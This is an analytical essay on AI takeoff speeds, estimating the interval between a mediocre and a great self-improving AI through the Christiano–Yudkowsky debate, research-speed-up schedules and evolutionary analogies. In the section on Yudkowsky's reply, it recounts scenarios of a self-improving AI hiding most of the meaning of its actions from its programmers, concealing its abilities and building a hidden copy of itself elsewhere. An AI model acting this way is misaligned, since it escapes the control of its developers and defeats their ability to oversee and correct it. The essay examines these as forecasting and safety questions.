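# How long a mediocre self-improving AI precedes a great one, and what the gap means for oversight

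## The disagreement over months and days

Recursive self-improvement is when AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. In an AI laboratory, this research consists of writing code, designing experiments, running them on large clusters of chips, and using the results to decide what to try next. People have long used good tools to make better tools, but their brains have changed little in ten thousand years. An AI that can do AI research can also work on the system doing the research, so many people in the field expect progress to speed up once such an AI exists.

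Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length: a slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

A narrower interval, the calendar time between the first mediocre self-improving AI and the first great one, matters more to anyone who has to oversee the technology. A mediocre self-improver adds noticeably to AI progress but does not yet drive it alone at great speed. A great self-improver improves AI far faster than human researchers could. During the gap between them, people can see AI speeding up AI research and can still study and correct systems whose abilities are not far beyond their own.

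In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could also design a better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes the passage, which gives no timescale. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued about the timescale in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* ("foom" is slang for AI that rapidly improves its own abilities). Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades, while Yudkowsky expected hours to years, depending on where one started counting. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky's post of 1 December 2008, argued that a self-improving process should either flatline or go foom, and that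 anything resembling the human pace of progress was extremely unlikely.

### Christiano's claim

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued the gradualist side in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. That is still fast by ordinary standards. Output currently takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay recounting the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

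Christiano's premises are that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would already transform the world almost as much. He bases both on the view that developers compete and try to make their systems as useful as possible, so nobody leaves a valuable intermediate version unbuilt for long.

Much of the essay then responds to arguments for a sudden jump. One is recursive self-improvement, in which powerful AI develops better AI and growth runs away. Christiano agreed that growth would accelerate, but argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. He expected an AI that slightly accelerates AI development to come first, followed by one that accelerates it significantly, and then one that accelerates it radically. Each would speed up growth that was already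 accelerating, and none would have to cause a sudden jump.

Christiano also considered a version of the objection in which some systems make a few improvements and then "fizzle out", while others keep finding more and more. A small difference between two systems could then determine whether one stagnates or grows explosively. He treated this as a form of another argument, that AI becomes able to learn anything once it crosses some threshold of generality, and he doubted that adding one missing ingredient would take AI across such a threshold all at once.

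The claim in *Takeoff Speeds* that a mediocre self-improving AI will precede a great one is meant to show only that recursive self-improvement isn't automatically evidence for a jump. It gives the order of events but not the time between them. Elsewhere in the essay, Christiano guessed that years, rather than months or decades, would separate AI that raises economic growth to something like 50 per cent a year from AI that raises it to 100 per cent. In another passage he used a shorter gap: if a developer can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been profitable for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world.

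### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered on 14 September 2021 by typing comments into a chat channel as he read the essay, and he and Christiano discussed it later that evening. They published the commentary and the conversation that November (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky said he was tired and not writing as calmly as such arguments require, which is a reason to treat his numbers with some caution.

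In a short reply to the point about self-improvement, he first objected that feedback loops do not turn small differences in design into small differences in output, and compared them to a nuclear chain reaction. He then wrote that humans took the last 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to put together AI systems, and that 10,000 years is an eyeblink on the scale of evolution. By analogy, he concluded that a mediocre self-improving AI would arrive a month before a great one, or perhaps an hour before if reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's expectations than his own views were. He said the trick in Christiano's sentence was that readers take "before" to mean "5 years before", when it could as well mean "5 days before".

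These figures are not equally well founded. The month comes from an analogy, and Yudkowsky did not show the arithmetic. He did not derive the hour, which reflects his sense that AI had already moved faster than he expected and could do so again. Five days illustrates how loosely the word "before" can be read. The five years he attributed to Christiano probably comes from the condition about world output. Earlier in the commentary, Yudkowsky had worked out that this condition would require an economically important AI to be built five years before the decisive one, allowing one year for the world to adopt it and four for it to double the economy. Christiano never put five years between mediocre and great self-improvement. Still, the figures range from an hour to five years, a ratio of roughly 44,000 to one.

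Both men accept that a mediocre self-improving AI will come before a great one. Yudkowsky complained that statements of this kind are often "true, but not the way the person visualized them". For instance, he granted that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its programmers will come before one able to hide its actions completely, but perhaps only two hours before.

Yudkowsky sketched what the mediocre stage might look like. A company has an AI working on a dozen experiments, tentatively helping to build smaller AIs. Its successor, applied to itself, produces a system substantially better at rebuilding AIs. The staff get excited and give that system ten times the computing power while they debate whether to tell anyone outside. The next system is general enough to realise that it should conceal its abilities, and it builds a hidden version of itself elsewhere.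 Yudkowsky stressed that this was one of many possible courses. He offered it to show that a precursor can contain nearly all of the final technology without giving the world much time or notice.

The Astral Codex Ten essay describes two ways to disagree with Christiano here. The first is to deny that any AI could do, say, two-thirds of the work of groundbreaking AI research without being able to do all of it. The second is to accept that such systems will exist but hold that AI will pass through the intermediate levels in hours or days. The month figure belongs to the second argument. The essay finds neither convincing. Some laboratories already have interns who do much of the work and a professor who solves the hardest problems, so partial contributions to research are clearly possible. Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, had probably made AI research a little easier without bringing superintelligence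 within days. The Codex example counts against a short gap only if the gap starts with a system that weak, and Yudkowsky had no reason to agree that it does.

That evening, Christiano said he expected AI output in any given field to rise gradually until it was comparable to human output. From that point, he would estimate the time to takeoff by how long AI takes to become twice as impactful, which he put at about a year "rather than weeks". The 2022 essay reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

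They also differed over how much the length of the gap matters. Yudkowsky wrote that whether it is an hour or a month makes little difference "given anything like current setups". He expected that operators who noticed the danger would be unable to fix it, and that if they held back, someone else would go ahead. When the two were looking for something to bet on, he said that in some sad scenarios there would be a tiny benefit if Christiano conceded the argument six months before the end. Christiano answered, "I care a lot about the 6 months before the end personally". Yudkowsky was less ready to dismiss six months than one. He said that he cared about them too, since he might have worked out a use for them by then, though he doubted other people's ability to notice what was happening.

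### Calendar time and thinking time

A machine may do far more in a month than people can, so a month may be a longer gap than it sounds. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky imagined minds running a million times as fast as human ones, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He was arguing against the assumption that computer chips would keep improving at their old pace once such minds were designing them, since he thought that pace depended on how fast human engineers think.

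The multiple of a million is a thought experiment, but thinking time and calendar time also diverge at smaller multiples. The table shows how much thinking one continuously running system would do in each interval from the 2021 exchange.

| Calendar time | At 10 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 50 years | 5,000 years | 5 million years |
| One month | 10 months | 83 years | 83,000 years |
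| Five days | 50 days | 14 years | 14,000 years |
| One hour | 10 hours | 6 weeks | 114 years |

Some of the disagreement may go away if AI thinks much faster than people, because Christiano's series of intermediate systems could then fit within Yudkowsky's month. A system that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person could go from mediocre to great in many small steps over eighty years of its own thinking, while people outside would see the whole change happen in a month.

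Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a three-week training run takes three weeks however fast its designer thinks. In the million-fold case, a simple calculation shortens the time between chip generations a million-fold, but the Astral Codex Ten essay concedes that other inputs would limit progress at such speeds. Disagreement over how much this compute bottleneck lengthens the gap is one of the main reasons estimates differ.

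### What an estimate has to settle

Estimating the gap requires defining its start and end. In 2021, Christiano suggested as a marker an AI that makes humans and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. Yudkowsky asked whether journal editors also had to work twice as fast, and Christiano replied that he meant the output of the whole system, including its actual bottlenecks. A looser starting point can make the gap much longer. If Codex counts as a mediocre self-improver, the gap had already lasted more than five years by December 2026, which rules out an estimate of a month. Yudkowsky made a similar point about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, writing that if it counted as a relevant precursor, "that clock has already started for all the good it does".

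Converting an estimate based on evolution, or on the amount of research still to do, into calendar time also requires assumptions about how much faster AI works than evolution or human researchers, and about how much of the work has to wait for experiments.

The disagreement needs to be checked against data, which was hard to find in 2021. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure AI progress as a whole and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano proposed tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls. Even an agreed measure would have shown little difference between their forecasts until the last stretch, because both men expected near-term trends to continue and disagreed about how those trends would end. Observations of AI that already speeds up AI research are more useful, since they come from the stage in dispute.

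The last step is to compare the gap with response time, the time people need to notice a change, confirm it, decide and act. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would demand decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them. How much faster depends on the institution. A laboratory can halt a training run in an afternoon, while a legislature can easily spend a month on a bill without reaching a vote.

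## Choosing where the gap starts and ends

Forecasters often give different dates for advanced AI because they are forecasting different events. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace part of the disagreement to such differences in definition. They add that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

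Definitions affect the gap between a mediocre self-improver and a great one more than they affect a single date, because the gap has two ends and may be short. Moving the starting point six months later hardly changes a forecast for 2047, but it can halve a one-year gap.

### What counts as mediocre

Christiano's marker is AI that makes humans and AI together twice as good at further progress. This is a 2x research speed-up, meaning that AI progress runs twice as fast as it would with human researchers alone. In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky tested this definition with a hypothetical case in which a narrow AI helps lay out a better chip, and researchers using that chip write in one month a paper that would otherwise have taken two. Christiano answered that this would count only if AI made every part of AI research twice as fast.

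That is a demanding standard, because if coding takes up half of a project and AI doubles the speed of coding, the project goes only 1.33 times as fast. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the AI developer Anthropic uses a similar threshold in its safety policy, which defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

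Other writers measure labour uplift, which is how much faster researchers do their own work with AI help. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* defines a "3x AI" as one that helps an AI company as much as having its employees work three times as fast. The baseline is a company using only the AI systems available to the public in January 2023. Research progress would speed up less than threefold, because experiments also need computing power. The essay predicts that 3x AI will arrive more than a year before AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. Comparing that gap with one measured from Christiano's line requires first converting labour uplift into research speed-up.

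The same definition allows companies a reasonable time, such as six months, to fit the AI into their work. A single system can therefore have two start dates, the day it exists and the day researchers get its full benefit, and the time between them may be as long as the gap itself.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction suggests a different start for the gap, just before improvement begins to sustain itself. In a reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out below a factor of 1 and grows above it. For AI, the factor is how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes. Yudkowsky wrote that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to hugely different behaviour, and a system at 0.999 would be his mediocre self-improver. He said that the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, at the University of Chicago,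 had an almost critical precursor "one hour earlier".

A process that has just passed the threshold of 1 isn't yet great. At 1.001, the improvement made in each round takes about 690 rounds to double. That is about 13 years if each round is a week-long experiment, or about half a day if each round takes a minute. Placing the mediocre system just below the threshold and the great one just above it therefore measures only how long it takes to cross the threshold. Christiano rejected threshold models, calling them "bonkers".

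The month in Yudkowsky's reply comes from another starting point, the humans of 10,000 years ago, whom he called mediocre at improving their mental systems. People have since improved their thinking through inventions such as writing and science, but the humans he started from did no AI research, so they have no research speed-up to compare with Christiano's 2x. Yudkowsky's analogy stops at people who can barely put together an AI system. Those people are the unaided researchers who set the 1x baseline on Christiano's scale, so the analogy ends before Christiano's gap begins.

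### What counts as great

The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a series of milestones that many forecasters now use. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines them as follows.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | All of an AI project's coding, replacing its coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, making human researchers obsolete |
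| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the project's best researcher by twice the margin between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice the margin between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The superhuman AI researcher is the earliest reasonable place to end the gap. Besides coding ability, it needs research taste as good as the top human researcher's, meaning judgement in setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. However, the definition doesn't specify how fast the research goes. An AI that did everything a laboratory's researchers do, at their pace, would replace them without speeding up progress. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, superintelligence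 follows this milestone within months. In others, progress stalls until the developer gets more computing power.

An interval that starts at the automated coder is longer than one that starts at the superhuman researcher, because it includes the time AI takes to acquire research taste. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60 per cent chance that it would follow within three. The model, run with his settings, gave 26 and 43 per cent. None of these figures applies to an interval that starts at the superhuman researcher.

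Top-expert-dominating AI is a stricter endpoint because the AI must match people even at tasks with little connection to AI research, such as those that depend on good vision. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* also requires the AI to work at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. A commenter objected that many jobs depend on experience AI won't have by default, such as an engineer's knowledge of one operation deep in the supply chain for computing hardware. An AI able to learn that job in a month with the engineer's help could still fail to meet the definition long after it had overtaken people at the tasks that matter most. The reply accepted the objection and excluded knowledge specific to one job.

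Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He doesn't specify how much "greatly" is, so two people could watch the same AI and date the arrival of superintelligence years apart. His takeoff categories have the same weakness. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. Bostrom also defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days and a moderate one as lasting months or years, so a takeoff of three weeks fits neither category.

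Some estimates instead mark the start and end by the share of jobs AI can do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. AI research accounts for very few jobs, so AI could double the speed of that research well before or well after reaching the 20 per cent mark. Davidson's three years is therefore not an estimate of the gap, though it may be a good estimate of how fast AI learns to do people's work.

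### One curve with gaps of months and days

In 2021 Christiano illustrated his view with a schedule, which he offered as an example, not a forecast. After AI first doubles the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The intervals would shrink this way if each doubling took the same amount of research, here a year's worth at the original pace (six months at 2x, three months at 4x). The table continues the schedule to 128x.

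| Research speed-up | Month reached | Time left until 128x |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0 | 11.8 months |
| 4x | 6 | 5.8 months |
| 8x | 9 | 2.8 months |
| 16x | 10.5 | 40 days |
| 32x | 11.25 | 17 days |
| 64x | 11.6 | 6 days |
| 128x | 11.8 | – |

If 128x counts as great, the gap is nearly a year when mediocre means 2x, about 40 days when it means 16x and about 6 days when it means 64x. The events and their dates are the same in each case, and progress never jumps. In Bostrom's categories, the takeoff would be moderate if measured from 2x and fast if measured from 64x.

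However many intervals follow, they add up to slightly less than twelve months. On a smooth curve through these points, the gap between a starting speed-up *a* and a final speed-up *b* is

24 × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) months.

When the start and end are far apart, the gap's length depends much more on the start. Moving the start from 2x to 4x shortens the gap by six months, while moving the end from 128x to 1,000,000x adds less than six days to a gap that starts at 2x.

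The formula also gives the starting point for a chosen gap. For a gap of one month before 128x, the mediocre system must already be at about 20x. A five-day gap requires a start at about 68x, and a one-hour gap requires about 127x, which is too high to call mediocre. No starting point on the curve gives a gap of five years. Christiano mentioned a 12-month doubling before the 6-month one, and if that was the step from 1x to 2x, the whole climb from unaided human research takes less than two years.

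Yudkowsky's month and a gap of nearly a year could therefore both be right, if his mediocre system was already making research 20 times as fast. Nothing in his reply shows that it was, and the real curve may have a different shape. The curve used here certainly breaks down before month twelve, when research would have to be infinitely fast. It may break down much sooner, because the step from 64x to 128x takes less than six days, which is too short for a three-week training run.

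### World output measures something else

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is based on economic output instead. World output must double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year means growth of 100 per cent. Economists already estimate world output, and people don't have to agree on a definition of intelligence to use the test.

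Slow takeoffs in this sense are the historical norm. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, meaning times when output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, when records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception.

Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, but he thought output was the wrong thing to watch. He expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, partly because he thought regulation and slow institutions hold the economy back more than a shortage of ideas does. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day but then spent years getting permission to sell it. He also expected the dangerous AI to be a research prototype,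 far ahead of anything on the market. The company that built it might be able to use the same technology for a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots and much else, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* adds that economic output responds late to advances in AI. After AI makes a product possible, companies may need years to design it, test it and build factories. Meanwhile, AI could improve research tools so quickly that much more dangerous successors already exist by the time one generation of technology has raised growth above 3 per cent a year.

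The essay's historical evidence is weaker. The essay notes that European powers ruled much of the world by 1700, while world growth really picked up only around 1850. A commenter answered that growth was already unusual by 1700, since Britain's population grew 0.14 per cent a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39 per cent a year from 1500 to 1700. A reply from the essay's side conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported the essay's case less than it had seemed to.

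Even smooth growth in AI can fail the test. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI and human workers as perfect substitutes, so total output is the sum of what each produces. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI output equals human output. AI output has grown from almost nothing to that level over the previous four years. With a little growth in human output, the economy has already doubled in that time, so takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as humans. The economy has grown by only about half in the four years before, so takeoff is fast.

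The comment appears to be Christiano's own. In it, he raises his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff on this test from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary, and notes that the result depends on how one values AI research relative to other work.

The test can't measure a gap of a year or less. On Christiano's own schedule, research would go from 2x to 128x before a four-year doubling that began at the same time was a quarter complete. The test may still be useful for judging how disrupted the world will be when very powerful AI arrives.

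### Picking the start to get the answer

Someone who wants to find a long gap can wait until a great self-improver exists and then search its history for something to call mediocre. Yudkowsky predicted that people would do this after any takeoff, however sudden, because there are always earlier systems that "presaged the final system". He noted that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew 80 per cent slower. Defining the start of the gap in advance by a measured effect, such as the speed of the whole field, avoids this mistake.

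Moving the start close to the end produces a short gap just as easily. The reactor an hour before it went critical is an example, and so is a start at 127x on the halving schedule. The claim that a mediocre system came only an hour before a great one is then true, but it leaves out the months in which people could have watched AI speed up research. Christiano's argument against such late starts was that if one system can take off in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could take off in a month, and that one would have taken off first. The argument assumes the smooth progress that Yudkowsky disputes. Still, anyone who proposes a very late start should be able to explain why slower systems did not take off earlier.

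Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that self-improvement has no exact starting moment, but that it is still useful to talk about a point at which it has clearly begun. That point is a convention, and people can agree on one before they know how long the gap will be.

### A checklist for other people's estimates

- Find out what the first system has to do, and whether anyone could have recognised it at the time.
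- Check whether "3x" means faster progress or faster researchers, and what it is compared with.
- See whether the clock starts when developers finish the system, when they release it or when researchers have learned to use it well.
- Look at the end as well. Replacing AI researchers, working many times faster than them and beating experts at every task are different achievements.
- Make sure the figure is an interval between two systems. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, but that year ran from the date of the interview, not from the first mediocre self-improver.
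- Move the start by one doubling and work out the gap again. If a year becomes six months, ask whether the estimate's conclusion still holds.

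## Converting the human-evolution timescale into AI time

Yudkowsky's one-month estimate is based only on the 10,000 years that people took to go from mediocre self-improvement to barely building AI. His 2021 exchange with Christiano contains no formula for converting 10,000 years into a month, so any such calculation is a reconstruction.

Two methods are plausible. The proportional method assumes that this stage takes up the same share of AI's history as it did of evolution. The thinking-speed method assumes that AI has to do about as much thinking as people did in those 10,000 years, but does it faster.

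Yudkowsky may have used neither method. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he looked back on his debate with Hanson and wrote that his model had made only vague qualitative predictions and that he lacked the data for numerical ones. But his 2021 comment contains a number, and working through both methods can show what one has to assume to get it.

### The proportional method

If the 10,000 years are a certain share of evolution, the matching stage of AI lasts for the same share of AI's history:

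gap = 10,000 years ÷ length of the evolutionary run-up × length of AI's history.

AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so its history is about 70 years long. The run-up is the stretch of evolution counted as leading to human intelligence. Yudkowsky did not say where it starts, so the table uses six starting points, each first with a round figure and then with the range of dates that scientists and other writers give.

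| Start of the run-up | Round figure | Gap | Range of dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 2.3 years | 300,000–765,000 years | 11 months–2.3 years |
| The genus *Homo* | 2.8 million | 3 months | 2.78 million | 3 months |
| Split from chimpanzees | 6.5 million | 39 days | 5.5–8.7 million | 29–46 days |
| Primates | 60 million | 4 days | 54–90 million | 3–5 days |
| Nervous systems | 600 million | 10 hours | 500–600 million | 10–12 hours |
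| Life | 3.8 billion | 1.6 hours | 4.1–4.3 billion | about 1.5 hours |

*Homo sapiens* lived in Africa more than 300,000 years ago, according to *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026). One could instead start the clock when the ancestors of modern people separated from those of the Neanderthals and Denisovans, which would roughly halve the gap. Genetic evidence puts their last common ancestor at 550,000 to 765,000 years ago. *Joshua Robinson co-author on a Nature article* (Boston University, 2025) reports fossils of the genus *Homo* from Ledi-Geraru in Ethiopia that are 2.78 million years old, though they are too fragmentary to assign to a species.

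Scientists disagree more about the split from chimpanzees. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* puts it between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. In *Parting ways*, d’Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues (2026) collected 202 published estimates ranging from 1.3 to 14 million years. They pooled the estimates based on whole genomes, leaving out any that would make the split more recent than the earliest widely accepted fossils of the human line. The result was 8.0 million years, with a range of 7.28 to 8.69 million. They warn that their way of averaging favours recent dates, because studies that find recent dates tend to report smaller errors. This disagreement changes the gap by about two and a half weeks.

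*Modeling the effects of climate risk on primates globally* dates the last common ancestor of primates to about 66.9 million years ago. *Inferring Fine‐Scale Mutation and Recombination Rate Maps in Aye‐Ayes (Daubentonia madagascariensis)* dates one of the earliest splits among primates to about 53.8 million years ago, and notes other molecular estimates of up to 90 million.

The round figure for life is probably too recent. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* estimates that the last common ancestor of everything alive today lived about 4.2 billion years ago. It already had genes for around 2,600 proteins and lived among other microbes, so life must have begun earlier. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, gives the same range of dates from molecular clocks but cautions that researchers must allow for non-biological influences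 when interpreting traces of early life.

The date for nervous systems has the weakest support. It is a rounded figure for "animal brains" from a list that Hanson published in a 2008 blog post and Yudkowsky quoted in this debate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* rounds the start of the Cambrian period to get the figure of 500 million years.

More precise dating would therefore change little. The widest range in the table changes the gap in its row by a factor of about two and a half, while moving from the top row to the bottom one changes it by a factor of more than 12,000. The choice of run-up determines whether the gap is months, days or hours.

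### Choosing a run-up

The formula can also be used to calculate the run-up from the gap. A gap of a month requires a run-up of about 8.4 million years, close to the newest date for the split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees throughout his commentary, so he may have had that split in mind, although the match could be a coincidence. A gap of five days requires about 51 million years, a little less than the age of the primates.

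Anyone who accepts the 10,000 years and the proportional method has to reject both extreme figures in the exchange, an hour and five years. An estimate of an hour would require a run-up of 6.1 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. An estimate of five years would require a run-up of 140,000 years, which is less than half the age of our species.

Yudkowsky's eyeblink metaphor suggests comparing the 10,000 years with a longer period of evolution than the one that gives a month. If the history of life lasted a single day, 10,000 years would take up about a fifth of a second, roughly the length of a blink. The same fraction of AI's 70-year history is an hour and a half.

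The estimate of a month also relies on unlike starting points. The human run-up starts with an ape that already had most of what a human brain has, while AI's history starts in 1956 with almost nothing. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that humans and chimpanzees share the vast majority of their neural architecture, and he called human intelligence the icing on a cake that is chimpanzee intelligence. Two adjustments make the comparison fairer, and both shorten the gap.

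One option is to start AI's history when it reached the level of a chimpanzee. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought this had not happened yet, writing that neither GPT-3 nor MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee. If AI reached that level immediately afterwards, the history that counts is about five years long, and the gap falls from a month to a little over two days. The other option is to keep all 70 years of AI's history and start evolution's with the first nervous systems, so that both histories begin with the earliest working examples of their machinery. The gap is then about ten hours.

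*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* contains a conversion similar to this last one. It maps the 500 million years since the Cambrian onto AI's history since Dartmouth, so the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year of AI development. The essay calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", and uses it to estimate the time from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI, which is a different interval. At that rate, 10,000 years correspond to about 12 hours.

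In 2013 Yudkowsky came close to arguing by proportion. He imagined that engineers needed eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species. He said he would be astonished if they then needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us. Nervous systems have existed for 600 million years and *Homo erectus* appeared 1.8 million years ago, so a strict proportion would give about three months for the second stage instead of ninety years. Yudkowsky did not make this calculation. He accepted that the difficulty of a task for engineers, relative to its difficulty for evolution, could change from one stage to the next. He claimed only that a second stage as long as the first would be very surprising, which is a more cautious conclusion from the same history than a figure of one month.

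Calendar years may also be a poor measure of how much evolution took place. The 2013 paper mentions a 2007 claim by Hawks and colleagues that human genes may have changed a hundred times as fast since farming began. If that is right, the last 10,000 years contain a million years of genetic change at the old rate. With a run-up from the chimpanzee split, the gap grows from a month to nearly eight years. This is surely too long, since much of the change may have involved traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat, or skin colour in different climates. But even if genes that affect thinking changed only three times as fast as before, the month would become three months.

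### The thinking-speed method

People made most of their progress in those 10,000 years by inventing things, with brains that hardly changed. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2021 when he wrote that humans learned to build nuclear plants with "added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware", which could develop far faster than brains evolve. That is a reason to convert the 10,000 years by the speed of thought and leave evolution out:

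gap = 10,000 years ÷ speed of AI thought relative to human thought.

This method doesn't require a run-up or a starting date for AI. The table applies it to the full 10,000 years and to the shorter period from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing.

| Speed relative to people | 10,000 years of thought | Socrates to Turing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 100 years | 24 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 2.4 years |
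| 10,000 times | 1 year | 88 days |
| 100,000 times | 37 days | 9 days |
| 1,000,000 times | under 4 days | 21 hours |

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calculated that minds running a million times as fast as ours would live through the period from Socrates to Turing in 20.9 hours. That period covers most of the history of philosophy and science up to the first computers, so the example gives a good sense of how much thought could fit into a day. It is only about a quarter of the 10,000 years.

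For the gap to last one month, AI would have to think about 120,000 times as fast as people, and for it to last one hour, 88 million times as fast.

According to the 2013 paper, neurons fire between 2 and 200 times a second, nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation in the brain gives off about a million times as much heat as the physical minimum. A machine could therefore think a million times faster than a human brain without breaking any physical law. We can't infer much from this about the speed of the first AI that can improve itself, because it will run on whatever hardware its developers have.

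A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that chips built specially for one AI model could run it one to two million times as fast as the brain. For GPT-3.5, this would take about 310,000 times the silicon area of an H100, Nvidia's AI chip, because every connection in the model would need its own circuit. The commenter adds that an AI as intelligent as a person would probably need many more connections.

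Yudkowsky used a lower speedup in the 2021 exchange. He described a hypothetical AI that its developers have made a hundred times as large and that can "run some thoughts 10000X as fast". At that speed, 10,000 years of thought take a year, which is twelve times his own estimate of the gap. The speedup applies only to some thoughts, so the rest would take longer.

In 2013 he also considered the opposite possibility, that the first advanced AI would need so much computing power that it thought more slowly than people, and he could not call it implausible. He doubted that faster hardware would drive an intelligence explosion, partly because the serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004. He expected the quality of a mind's design to matter more than its speed or size, and all of these to matter more than the number of minds. A better-designed mind might need much less than 10,000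 years of thought to make the same progress. The thinking-speed method cannot account for better design, so it may overstate the gap.

People also spend most of their time on things other than useful thought. In a footnote, Yudkowsky guessed that the thoughts separating him from the person he had been 16 years earlier would fill about twenty days if he had thought them one after another, or about a third of one per cent of the time. If the same were true of everyone, the 10,000 years would contain only about 34 years of useful thought, and an AI a thousand times as fast as a person could finish in under two weeks. A half-joking guess about one man is weak evidence, but the correction must shorten the estimate, because AI does not sleep or spend twenty years at school.

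Another assumption could instead make the estimated gap too short. The method treats AI as running at full speed from the start of the gap, although a mediocre self-improver might reach that speed only by improving itself. Suppose AI starts at human speed and doubles its speed after every 1,000 years' worth of thought. The first 1,000 years' worth takes 1,000 calendar years, and all 10,000 take almost 2,000. If AI starts at 10,000 times human speed and doubles in the same way, it finishes in about ten weeks. The length of the gap therefore depends most on the mediocre system's speed, and the examples of million-fold speed describe much later machines.

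Estimates of how fast technology will advance with AI are far lower than any of these speeds. Forethought suggests that AI could bring about a century of progress in a few years, roughly 20 to 50 times the normal rate. At that rate, 10,000 years of progress would take two to five centuries. The comparison isn't exact, because progress also takes experiments, which don't speed up just because thinking does.

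### Changing the 10,000 years

Yudkowsky did not explain why he chose 10,000 years. The period begins around when farming did, which fed more people but did not directly help them think. Elsewhere in the commentary, he gave written language and science as examples of inventions that let improvements build on one another, but writing is about 5,000 years old and modern science about 400.

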